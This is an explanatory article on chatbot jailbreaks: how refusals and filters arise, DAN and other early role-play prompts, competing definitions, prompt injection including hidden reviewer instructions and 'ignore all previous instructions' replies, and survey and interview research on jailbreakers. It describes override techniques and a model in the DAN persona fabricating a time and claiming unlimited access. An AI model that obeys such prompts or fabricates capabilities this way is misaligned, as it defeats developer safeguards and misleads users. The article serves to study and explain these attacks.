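# What a chatbot jailbreak is: adding text to a prompt to get past a model's default response

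## Default responses, and how "jailbreak" came to mean a prompt

A chatbot jailbreak is text that a user adds to a request to get an answer the model would otherwise withhold. The aim is usually to get past a refusal, but some people also use the word for text that gets past other unhelpful behavior, such as cutting a long piece of code short. The added text is mostly ordinary language, entered in the same box as the request.

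### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the program on text. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1, as *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. The output stops when the software picks an end marker, which is a token with a probability like any other, according to the essay *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026).

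The text the model starts from is the prompt. It contains the user's latest message, everything earlier in the conversation that still fits, and any instructions that a company has put in front. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The prompt appears in every factor, so a word added to the prompt can change all of them. Most added words have little effect, but a few have a large one. The formula does not distinguish the words that state a request from the words around them.

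A model's default response is what it tends to answer when a request comes plainly, with nothing added. Refusals, like other answers, are a matter of likelihood rather than a rule the model looks up. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, calculates a model's refusal probability for a prompt by adding up the probabilities of a list of stock phrases, such as "I cannot". Refusals are repetitive enough that even cruder measures are useful. According to *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and examining chatbots, Meta's small model Llama 3 8B Instruct begins most of its refusals with the word "I". Its answers to harmless requests begin in more varied ways, and the most likely first word, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that "I can't" covered about 88% of refusals by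 another small Llama model. In a set of 11,000 prompts, that model failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones.

The tendency to refuse comes from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Without post-training, users would get plausible internet content, much of it inappropriate, the computer scientist Matt Fredrikson told Science News. In this stage, developers train the model on sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. They also give it awkward requests and adjust its parameters to make bad answers less likely. People do much of the work of judging which answers are bad, but models do some of it too. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has its model criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles, Fortune (2026) reported.

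Post-training leaves most of what the model has learned in place. In Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, describes it as changing how a model expresses things without removing the underlying information. A jailbreak can work because the model can still produce the withheld answer, which post-training has only made improbable.

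Companies also shape answers after training through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that users do not normally see. These instructions can come from more than one company. OpenAI distinguishes its own system messages from those of developers, the businesses that build applications on its models. Anthropic calls such businesses operators. A system prompt gives the model more text to continue from without changing its parameters, and it can change the default response considerably. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that a system prompt stressing safety strengthens a model's tendency to refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a milder example. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI wants the model to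 say that it can't answer in miles and to give the distance in kilometres. The restriction is specific to that application, and the user may never learn where it came from.

Unlike a default response, a filter comes from a separate piece of software, which checks text entering or leaving the model and blocks whatever fails the check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the model from the product around it, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. Science News describes one simple filter, which measures how random a prompt looks. Researchers proposed it after others had found that certain strings of gibberish could make models answer requests they normally refused. The filter blocks text that does not read like language, whether or not the request is harmful. Another group soon produced strings that had a similar effect but were intelligible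 enough to pass. A user may not be able to tell a filter from a refusal by the model, since both can end in a short message declining to help. But wording that makes the model less likely to refuse does not necessarily get past a filter, so a user who has persuaded the model to answer may still find the answer blocked.

### The defaults a user meets

Refusal is the most noticeable default, and it shades into others. The researchers behind *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* sorted answers into four types of refusal and five types of compliance, and one of the five was an answer with a disclaimer attached. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI worked through many everyday cases. Together with one from a blog post, they give a fair picture of what people run into:

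- Refusal, in whole or in part. Suppose that OpenAI has told the model never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions contain that word. The intended reply is that it can't help with that, because the instructions are confidential. Where only part of a request is off limits, OpenAI's models since GPT-5 mostly give a brief explanation and then whatever help is allowed.
- Disclaimers. A user who gets dizzy on standing up receives the likely explanation, along with advice to see a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.
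- Hedging. Asked how many species of large animal died out in the last ice age, the model should offer "over 100" or a range. An exact 127 would be wrong in spirit even if someone had once counted 127.
- Brevity. A user wants every variable renamed in a long Python file, and the model shows the general pattern and leaves the rest to the user.
- Reading level. A plain question about quantum physics tends to get an answer pitched at an adult. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, suggested asking for an explanation fit for a ten-year-old, with analogies to fire trucks.

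Any of these is a response barrier if it keeps someone from the answer they asked for. They differ in who may remove them. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and the top two ranks, which hold most of the safety prohibitions, are fixed limits that neither users nor developers can override. Most of the remaining rules are changeable defaults, and a hint is enough to override those in the lowest rank. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. Only some people can change the rules in between. OpenAI put the disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions at the developer's rank, so a business could switch it off in its own application but a customer using that application could not.

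OpenAI has since revised the document, and on 29 October 2026 it announced a reorganised edition in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the style rules are gone and that most of the remaining rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

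A document of this kind records how a company intends its model to behave, which can differ from what the model does. OpenAI classed the half-finished Python file as a violation of its guidance, and it acknowledged in 2025 and again in 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. So a response that gets in a user's way may come from a safety rule, a default style that the user is welcome to change, or a shortcoming of training, and the user can't always tell which from the response.

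### From restricted computers to ChatGPT

People in computing used the word "jailbreak" before it was applied to chatbots. The term may have started with Unix, a family of operating systems, where an administrator can confine a program or a user to one part of the file system. This arrangement is sometimes called a jail, and breaking out of it gave access to the files outside. The modern sense took hold from 2007 onwards among iPhone owners, who used the word for removing Apple's restrictions so that their phones would run software Apple had not approved. Apple closed the gaps with updates, and owners looked for new gaps.

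OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 4 December, Willison wrote that he had seen people refer to "jailbreaking" the model. In the game he described, the player opens a new chat, asks plainly for ideas for crimes, and receives a polite refusal with a suggestion to talk to a friend or a professional. The player then tries to talk the model into answering, for instance by presenting the request as help with a novel. Willison insisted that the plain request come first because it made the game harder. Earlier messages stay in the prompt, and he thought an opening refusal made further refusals more likely. For the same reason, once the model had begun to comply, the player could ask for more.

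Willison also distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection, a term already in use that autumn. Prompt injection targets applications that combine their own trusted instructions with text from elsewhere, and instructions in that text override the application's own. ChatGPT in December 2022 was a simpler case, in which a user tried to change the answers of a model trained to refuse. A few days after ChatGPT's release, Willison had a hunch that such workarounds could not be fixed, because a model that predicts the next word cannot learn an absolute prohibition.

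The best-known early jailbreak dates from the same month. It asked ChatGPT to play a second AI called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which had none of the usual restrictions and could never say that something was impossible. In one version, which Kotaku credits to a user named walkerspider, ChatGPT answered twice, once as itself and once as DAN. When asked for the date and time, ChatGPT said as itself that it could not provide them, but as DAN it gave a date and a time to the minute, though it still had no access to a clock. It also claimed as DAN that it could access any information it wanted. By February 2023 users were also threatening DAN with death if it did not comply, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2023) republished.

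Early news coverage, such as Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, likened the practice to jailbreaking an iPhone to use unsanctioned apps. Early in 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat, where he gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could submit prompts, try them and vote on how well they worked. Albert told Rachel Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that getting an answer the model would not otherwise give felt like unlocking the next level in a video game.

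Some of the uses in Metz's report were plainly dangerous, including getting directions for building weapons, but others were not. Albert used jailbreak prompts to get imitations of Ernest Hemingway. ChatGPT would write these anyway, but he thought the jailbroken ones were closer to Hemingway's concise style. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had resisted doing. It eventually picked Gonzaga University. So four months after Willison's post, people were already using "jailbreak" both for getting weapons instructions and for getting a better imitation of a writer's style.

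As with phones, a user jailbreaks a chatbot by getting around a restriction the vendor has set, and the vendor's next update may undo the work. Metz reported that a role-play prompt that had worked on the original ChatGPT model worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which was then new. Riedl expected a race in which new jailbreaks replaced those that stopped working. DAN was written for a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so its success in 2022 is not evidence about the models of 2026.

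Otherwise, jailbreaking a chatbot is unlike jailbreaking a phone, which alters the device's software until something reverses the change. A jailbreak prompt changes neither code nor parameters, so the model stays the same for every other user, and for the same user in a fresh chat. (People who download a model's parameters can edit them to weaken its refusals, which is much closer to jailbreaking a phone.) The prompt's effect normally lasts only while its text remains in the conversation, because the model has no link to earlier turns except the text it receives again each time. The effect can end before the conversation does, since ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, possibly without the user noticing. It could also outlast the conversation in products that carry material from past chats into new ones. OpenAI added guidance for this kind of context in October 2026.

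## Wide and narrow definitions compared

Almost everyone who uses the word "jailbreak" would apply it to a prompt that gets bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot. People disagree about milder cases. Some researchers judge by what the user was trying to do, and others by whether the answer broke a safety policy or went against the developer's wishes. Many users care only whether the chatbot finally did what they asked.

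### What each definition turns on

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines jailbreaking by intent, as manipulating prompts in order to bypass constraints that developers have imposed. The user adds text *p* to a question *q* that the model is expected not to answer on its own, hoping that *p* + *q* will get an answer. An unsuccessful attempt therefore counts as jailbreaking, but getting a forbidden answer by accident does not. The constraints can be "ethical, legal, or any other forms", so the definition as written also covers rules about tone or length. For their experiments, Yu and colleagues needed a list of forbidden content. They found no universal standard of harm and adopted OpenAI's policy, so they measured a narrower group of jailbreaks than their definition covers.

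Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences, put more weight on the outcome. For them a jailbreak is a procedure meant to make a safety-trained model violate its safety policies. They start from a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse, $P_{\rm harm}$, and the attacker applies a transformation *T* to it to get the jailbreak prompt:

$$P_{\rm j} = T(P_{\rm harm})$$

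(The letter *P* stands for a prompt here, not for a probability.) The model produces a response *R* to the jailbreak prompt. A function called a judge then compares the response with the request the attacker began with, and the attack has succeeded if

$$\mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{\rm harm}) = \text{true}$$

The judge function takes the original request as input, not the disguised one. Suppose an attacker wraps a forbidden question in a short story, and the model replies with a story that contains no forbidden information. The reply satisfies $P_{\rm j}$ but not $P_{\rm harm}$, so the attack has failed. *T* need not add anything to the request. Some of the attacks that Xu and colleagues review reorder its words, and others build up to it over several turns of conversation.

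Researchers have to check whether a model does "normally refuse" a given prompt. More than a third of a set of harmful prompts drew no refusal from the small Llama model in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. If a researcher disguised one of those prompts and the model answered, the judge would report a successful jailbreak even though the model hadn't refused the original prompt.

In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) define a jailbreak in terms of an application that a business has built on a model. They call an output misaligned if it does not follow the developers' intent, and a jailbreak is malicious text that someone supplies to cause misalignment. In their example, the developers of a translation program have told the model to translate English sentences into Spanish, and a user types a request for the word "Hello" in Hindi. The developers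 want the whole request translated into Spanish. If the model produces a Hindi sentence instead, Rao and colleagues count the model as jailbroken, whether or not the Hindi is correct.

A Hindi greeting is harmless, so "malicious" here means little more than deliberate. Rao and colleagues also count text as a jailbreak if it makes an application print its confidential instructions or print nothing at all. An attack can fail at its goal and still count, for example when an attempt to extract the instructions makes the system stop producing output. One technique they list is pleading, in which the user insists that the model can do the task and that they really need it done.

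In popular use, jailbreaking a chatbot can mean just getting it to do what you want. Albert's Hemingway imitations and Riedl's basketball forecast, both from early 2023, are jailbreaks in this sense. This definition requires only that a user was dissatisfied with the first answer and satisfied with a later one, with no need for a policy or a judge.

### The wide sense as a comparison of probabilities

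The popular sense can be made more exact, because a default response is a matter of likelihood. Let *x* be the request and *a* the added text. Let *A* be the set of answers that would do what the user asked but that fall outside the model's default response. In the wide sense, *a* is a jailbreak for *x* if it makes an answer from *A* clearly more likely:

$$\Pr(y \in A \mid x, a) > \Pr(y \in A \mid x)$$

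Each side is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in *A*. The set excludes answers that are merely unusual. A string of gibberish added to the prompt that made the model ramble would change its default response without bringing the user any closer to an answer.

In a hypothetical example, a user wants every variable renamed in a long Python file. In 100 fresh chats with the plain request, the model returns the complete file 5 times and an abbreviated version 95 times. The user then adds a sentence asking for every line, and in another 100 chats the model returns the complete file 80 times. The estimated probability of getting the complete file has risen from 0.05 to 0.80, a 16-fold increase. The added sentence is a jailbreak in the wide sense, even though the request is harmless.

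The 80 successes mean little unless they are compared with the 5 from the plain request. On the same invented figures, a user who sent the plain request in 20 fresh chats would have about a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of getting the complete file at least once. Someone who tried 20 different phrasings, none of which had any effect, would have the same chance and would probably credit whichever phrasing came just before the success. An anecdote about a prompt that finally worked therefore cannot rule out chance.

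The baseline can also differ between users. OpenAI lists custom instructions and memory among the features that surround its models, and a saved preference for complete files could raise the right-hand side of the inequality for one user but not another. The first user might then get the file without the added text that the second would need.

The request is harder to separate from the added text under the wide definition than under the narrow one. A forbidden question is the same question with or without a story around it. But someone who asks for an explanation of quantum physics for a ten-year-old, or in French, has arguably made a different request from someone who just asks about quantum physics. If every such phrase counted as added text, almost any detailed prompt would be a jailbreak. The wide definition is therefore useful only if it requires a response barrier, meaning that the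 default kept the user from the answer they wanted. Applying that test requires knowing what the user wanted, which the plain request may not show.

The narrow definition uses the same comparison but replaces *A* with a smaller set, *F*, the answers to *x* that a fixed limit forbids. Neither definition sets a threshold for how much the probability must increase. A single success shows only that the probability is above zero, and Xu and colleagues warn that an attack with a high success rate may still fail to reproduce consistently.

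### Which defaults users may change

Whether an answer belongs in *F* depends on the developer's rules. OpenAI kept its order of authority when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz found that users can still override user-level principles with an explicit instruction, and the guidelines below them with just a hint. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely.

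Because of the requirement to be explicit, the same text can, oddly, be acceptable or a failure depending on how the user prompts for it. In March 2026 OpenAI gave truthfulness and objectivity as examples of user-level defaults. A user who wants a different factual stance is supposed to ask for it outright, so that everyone can see the change. On that reasoning, a user may openly request a one-sided essay, but OpenAI would regard it as a failure if the model drifted into writing the same essay after an hour of hints. Tone is treated differently, and someone who asks the model to roast them should generally get a roasting, despite a low-ranking policy against abuse.

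Users cannot lift OpenAI's hard rules by either route. In March the company described these rules as mostly prohibitions, aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority itself. Mowshowitz found that the October text puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. On 29 October, OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the top rank to the user's, which on paper turned those precautions from a fixed limit into a default that users can change. Mowshowitz relays an opinion from Anthropic's model Claude Opus that the move changes nothing functionally.

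Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. According to its post *Claude's new constitution*, it reserves absolute rules, called hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behavior. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out the company's intentions for the model, give the example of significant help with a bioweapons attack. They favor firm rules where errors would be severe, partly because clear rules make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly, as a jailbreak does. For most other matters they prefer judgment, because rules often fail to anticipate the situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly.

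Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to refuse the most dangerous requests even when the user's explanation is true. For example, they want it to withhold content that would give real help towards a bioweapon even from a person who probably needs it for vaccine research, because the risk of helping the wrong person is too high. They leave a large range of other requests to Claude's judgment and want it to consider context, so a sentence that changes Claude's answer to one of these requests may be working as Anthropic intended.

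Calling a behavior a "default" does not always mean that users may change it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude, by default, not to share its own opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. They list sharing them among the things Claude should not do merely because a user told it to.

### Whether authority settles the matter

Documents like these suggest defining a jailbreak as a change to the model's answer that the user had no authority to make. Under this test, neither the roasting nor the request for a ten-year-old's physics lesson is a jailbreak. The test also sensibly excludes prompts that correct the model's mistakes. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid errors such as refusing a reasonable request over very unlikely harms or misjudging a request as harmful because of superficial features. A user who rewords such a request and gets an answer has received what Anthropic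 wanted them to have. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company and the model responds with ethical questions. OpenAI classes that response as a violation, so a user who tells the model to skip the ethics is correcting an error.

The test works less well for restrictions that have nothing to do with safety. In OpenAI's example of an application limited to metric units, a user who got the model to give the distance to the sun in miles would have overridden the developer's instruction without authority. Under the test, this is a jailbreak, even though the number is in any encyclopedia. Counting only the limits set by the company that trained the model would exclude this case and bring the test close to the narrow sense. But it would also exclude the translation program and most of the cases that concern businesses building on another company's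 model.

False statements cause a different difficulty. Suppose two people ask a model the same question about a dangerous dose, each saying they are a nurse, and the developer is content for nurses to have the answer. One of them is lying. The added text is the same and has the same effect on the probabilities, but only the real nurse is entitled to the answer, and nothing in the conversation shows which person that is.

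Users may also be unable to tell what they are allowed to change, since the system prompt is usually hidden and models do not always follow the published rules. A person could exceed their authority without realising it, and Yu and colleagues would not call that jailbreaking. The test is even harder to apply when people run a downloaded model on their own computers and write the system prompt themselves. It is useful for deciding whether a user broke a published rule, as long as the decision is based on the rule and not on what the model refused. It does not show whether the answer was dangerous.

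### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to five cases. In each case, the chatbot is general-purpose, the operator has added no restrictions, and the attempt works.

| Case | Intent to evade a constraint | Safety policy violated | Developer's intent defeated | Wide sense | No authority to make the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a simpler explanation | No | No | No | Yes, if the usual level was a barrier | No |
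| Asking for a whole code file | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coaxing out a sports forecast | Probably | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Rewording a wrongly refused question | Arguably | No | No | Yes | No |
| Obtaining prohibited instructions | Yes, if deliberate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree only on the prohibited instructions, and even there an intent-based definition excludes users who got them by accident. This is a weakness, because the instructions are just as dangerous however the user got them. Intent is also hard to establish afterwards, because a chat log doesn't record why people typed what they did.

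It is unclear whether the sports forecast was a jailbreak in the narrow sense. Riedl used a jailbreak prompt, so he presumably meant to get past something. But he did this in early 2023, before OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, so he had no such document to consult on whether the model's reluctance was a policy or an accident of training. For Yu and colleagues, and for anyone applying the authority test, whether he jailbroke the model depends on which it was, but in the wide sense he did so either way.

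The most consequential disagreement is over whether rewording a wrongly refused question counts as a jailbreak. The user does mean to get past a refusal. Yu and colleagues' definition covers constraints that the developers imposed, and a mistaken refusal is not quite that. But their account of a jailbreak prompt refers to the model's "established behavioral restrictions", which might include it. If it does, a person correcting the model's error falls into the same class as an attacker. Xu and colleagues avoid this because their definition starts from a harmful request, but it also leaves out the wrongly refused user. A developer that measured only successful attacks on harmful requests could improve its score by making the model refuse more of everything, and the score would not reflect the harmless questions it refused.

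If a definition is based on safety policy, what counts as a jailbreak also depends on whose policy it is. The same prompt and answer can be a jailbreak of one company's chatbot and ordinary use of another's if only the first company forbids that answer. This problem is worse for Rao and colleagues' definition, because every application can have its own rules and many developers keep theirs confidential. But their definition also covers failures that are important to businesses, such as leaked instructions or a translation program that stops translating.

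The wide definition includes too much, which is the opposite fault to that of the safety-policy definition. A count of jailbreaks based on it would combine requests for complete code files with requests for weapons instructions, so the total would be a poor measure of danger. A company that tried to block everything the definition covers would block much of the ordinary use of its product. The wide definition is useful to researchers because it groups harmless and harmful cases, which lets them test whether similar wording changes the model's response in both. It does not settle whether the two kinds of case work the same way inside the model.

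### Prompt injection

Rao and colleagues treat "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as two names for the same thing. They trace "prompt injection" to 2022 blog posts, including Willison's, and note that other posts soon used "jailbreak" with the same meaning. Willison, however, distinguished the two terms. By his distinction, the Hindi translation is a prompt injection because the user's text overrode the application's own instruction and no safety rule was involved.

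Text planted by a third person can fall outside both definitions. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, mention research papers containing hidden instructions that tell an AI reviewer to give only a positive review. A referee who gives such a paper to a model and asks for a frank assessment could instead get praise that the paper's author arranged. In a jailbreak, the user adds the text and wants the result, but here the user is deceived. This is not a jailbreak in the narrow sense, because the praise breaks no safety policy, or in the wide sense, because the planted text makes the answer the user asked for less likely.

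OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models uses "prompt injection" as the general term for input that changes a model's behavior in unintended ways, and "jailbreaking" for the form in which the attacker's input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols. A good technical argument for this is that the model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any attached document as one run of tokens, and jailbreaks and other prompt injections both depend on words in one part outweighing words in another.

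The argument for two terms is that the problems involve different people and call for different remedies. An application's designer can limit what the model can do after it reads an untrusted document. This protects the user from whoever wrote the document, but doesn't stop a user from asking for forbidden instructions directly. According to Mowshowitz, the list of risks in OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers, while the previous edition had a single entry for harmful instructions. The categories can still overlap, since text planted in a document may be designed to get the model past a safety rule.

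One practice on social media is harder to classify. People who suspect that a language model runs an account posting political messages sometimes reply with a command to ignore all previous instructions, followed by a harmless request. In the example that Day and colleagues reproduce, an account with a Russian flag as its picture has been posting propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Someone tells it to disregard its instructions and give a cupcake recipe, and it posts one. Day and colleagues recommend this as a nonviolent way for ordinary users to expose automated accounts. The exchange is public, and if the account belongs to a person, the worst result is likely to be some confusion.

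The paper calls the practice jailbreaking in its title and a prompt injection attack in the caption to the example. The example does not fit the paper's fuller description of either term. The paper describes jailbreaks as attempts to elicit behavior that a model was trained to avoid, and developers do not train models to avoid cupcake recipes. It says prompt injection involves concealing a prompt so that people have trouble noticing it, but anyone can read the reply in the example. The example does fit the looser definition given elsewhere in the paper, which is getting around the instructions that a model has received.

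Under the definitions in the table, the recipe violates no safety policy, but it defeats the intent of whoever set up the account, so Rao and colleagues would count it as a jailbreak. It is also a prompt injection in Willison's sense, because the application passes the stranger's reply to the model. The authority test gives an odd result because the stranger has no authority over the account, but its owner may not have had the model developer's permission to use the model for covert propaganda either.

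The evidence that the method works is thin. The cupcake exchange comes from an unverified screenshot, and Day and colleagues ran no trials of their own. A person might post a recipe as a joke. Day and colleagues also acknowledge that a bot able to resist the command could pass for a human, a problem that may grow as models improve.

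## Surveys and interviews: who tries to get past a refusal, and why

In 2024, about a quarter of weekly chatbot users in the UK said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Grosse and Ebert (2025) reported this figure in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a wider study of risky habits such as uploading untrusted files and sharing passwords. They define jailbreaking broadly, as an attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations, so the figure includes harmless requests and failed attempts.

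### A survey of weekly users

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these adults, 1,166 (35.7%) used ChatGPT or something similar at least once a week, and 1,043 of those users completed the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert removed 137 people who failed a quality check, finished implausibly fast or said they did not use chatbots after all. That left 906, of whom 93% used ChatGPT.

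People may do what researchers call jailbreaking without thinking of it as that, so none of the questions used the word. Respondents instead went through four steps:

1. Had the chatbot ever intentionally refused an answer or a task, for example by telling them it was not allowed to answer?
2. How had they noticed?
3. Had they ever tried to make it output something it had at first refused?
4. What was their motivation for trying?

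Only people who had encountered a refusal went on to the later steps. Three volunteers who tried an early version of the survey found all four questions unclear, and Grosse and Ebert reworded them before launching it.

| Answer | People | Share of the 834 with a recorded answer | Share of all 906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never met a refusal | 483 | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| Met one once | 186 | 22.3% | 20.5% |
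| Met one several times | 165 | 19.8% | 18.2% |
| Tried once to get past a refusal | 114 | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Tried several times | 117 | 14.0% | 12.9% |

In total, 231 people had tried, which is about 28% of the 834 whose answers to the first question appear in the results and about 25% of all 906. Grosse and Ebert use both figures. The 25% figure in effect counts the 72 people without a recorded answer as never having tried.

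A third, more informative measure covers only the 351 people who had met a refusal, about two thirds of whom had tried to get past one. Most of the others in the sample had never met a refusal, so the overall figure depends heavily on how often chatbots refused in 2024. If models refused less, fewer people would try to get past them, even if attitudes stayed the same.

Multiplying the 25% by the share of adults who were weekly users gives about 9% of UK adults. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed, and it leaves out anyone who used a chatbot less than once a week.

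The questions were also fairly imprecise. The only affirmative answers were "Yes, once" and "Yes, frequently", so someone who had tried twice in two years had no accurate option. Grosse and Ebert report "Yes, frequently" as "several times". Nobody had to say what they had asked for, what they had typed or whether it had worked, so a person who just sent the same request again could count as having tried. Some of the reported refusals may not have been refusals, since 47 people said they had noticed one because the chatbot produced an error.

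These findings all rely on people's own accounts. Grosse and Ebert kept the survey anonymous so that people would be less tempted to give respectable answers, but anonymity does not help people remember a chat from a year earlier. The results also come from one country, and from a time when fewer people used chatbots. Pew Research Center found that about half of US adults were using them in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. The newer users may push back more or less often than the users of 2024 did. No later survey appears to have repeated the question with a representative sample.

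### The reasons they gave

Respondents could choose more than one reason for trying. Exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries was the most common, with 129 people, followed by entertainment with 121 and obtaining information with 120. Slightly more than half of the 231 chose each one. The overlap was large, with 65 people giving two reasons and 38 giving all three. (Grosse and Ebert put the number with a single reason at 191, but their other counts add up only if it was 126.)

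Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was "writing a book with AI help" and wanted a gory scene. The comment as typed says that the chatbot would describe it, but the person presumably meant that it would not. The other knew that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly" and felt that they were "doing nothing wrong". Definitions of jailbreaking disagree about users like this one, who are wrongly refused. The questionnaire had no option for correcting a mistake, so others in the same position may have ticked "To obtain desired information". The number of attempts that began with a misreading is therefore unknown.

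The list of reasons was limited in other ways. Its first draft had only two, and Grosse and Ebert added exploring boundaries after their volunteers suggested it. The questions also covered only chatbots that people used themselves, so they left out the motive Day and colleagues describe, which is exposing automated accounts run by someone else.

Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried to get past a refusal. The 231 people who had tried included 168 of the 520 men in the sample (32%) and 60 of the 380 women (16%), a statistically significant difference. Men may meet more refusals, or they may be more likely to persist after one, but the published counts do not separate these explanations. Just under 60% of the men who had tried gave entertainment as a reason, compared with 35% of the women, but the differences in motive were not statistically significant.

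People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried, as were the newest and the longest-standing users. Age made no significant difference. Grosse and Ebert then considered such traits together in a regression and found no significant predictor. The model's p-value was 0.3, meaning that if none of the traits mattered, chance alone would produce a fit at least this good about 30% of the time.

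The two results are hard to reconcile. Grosse and Ebert suggest that some traits, such as skill with technology and skill with chatbots, may have been too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects. That can obscure which trait matters, but it would not normally keep a twofold gap between men and women from showing up in the model's overall fit. They give detailed regression results only for other behaviors, so the reason for the mismatch is unclear. The gap exists in this sample, but the survey is weak evidence that gender, age or skill helps predict whether someone will push back.

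### What early enthusiasts said

Most of the survey's respondents were ordinary users. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who were much more committed. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, the first two months after ChatGPT's release. Inie and colleagues started with the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included researchers, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who were not, but only four agreed to take part.

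The interviewers let participants choose their own name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and four prompt injection, and only two called it jailbreaking. Others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". One participant liked these magical names because they were a reminder that nobody understood why a given prompt worked, and that it was unwise to believe your own hype. Participants most often described the model as a fortress, with walls and guards to get around. A single attack usually took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

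Inie and colleagues chose the term "red teaming", which in the military means playing the enemy to find weaknesses in one's own defences. They describe the activity as a manual search for a model's limits, done without malice, in which people build on each other's discoveries.

Most participants did it for fun. One wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax. He didn't get it, so he asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings, and he found the result much more entertaining than a fight. Curiosity was another strong motive. One participant described wondering whether a model would do a certain thing and then losing an hour or two to trial and error.

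Many participants also worried about what the technology might do. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his company's models under control, because they failed against a clever opponent. Some attacked models for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do so. Many mentioned the attention that a good example could bring. One posted ChatGPT's rewrite of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it.

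Curiosity and fun match two of the three reasons in the UK survey, but the interviews cannot show how common either is, because Inie and colleagues wanted to map the range of motives and mostly avoided counting. The finding that participants meant no harm needs particular caution because it rests on what they said about themselves, and Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The researchers also recruited people who published their prompts openly, and treated open sharing as part of what they were studying. Someone who wanted help with fraud would have had little reason to take part, and evidence about such people has to come from records of what they typed.

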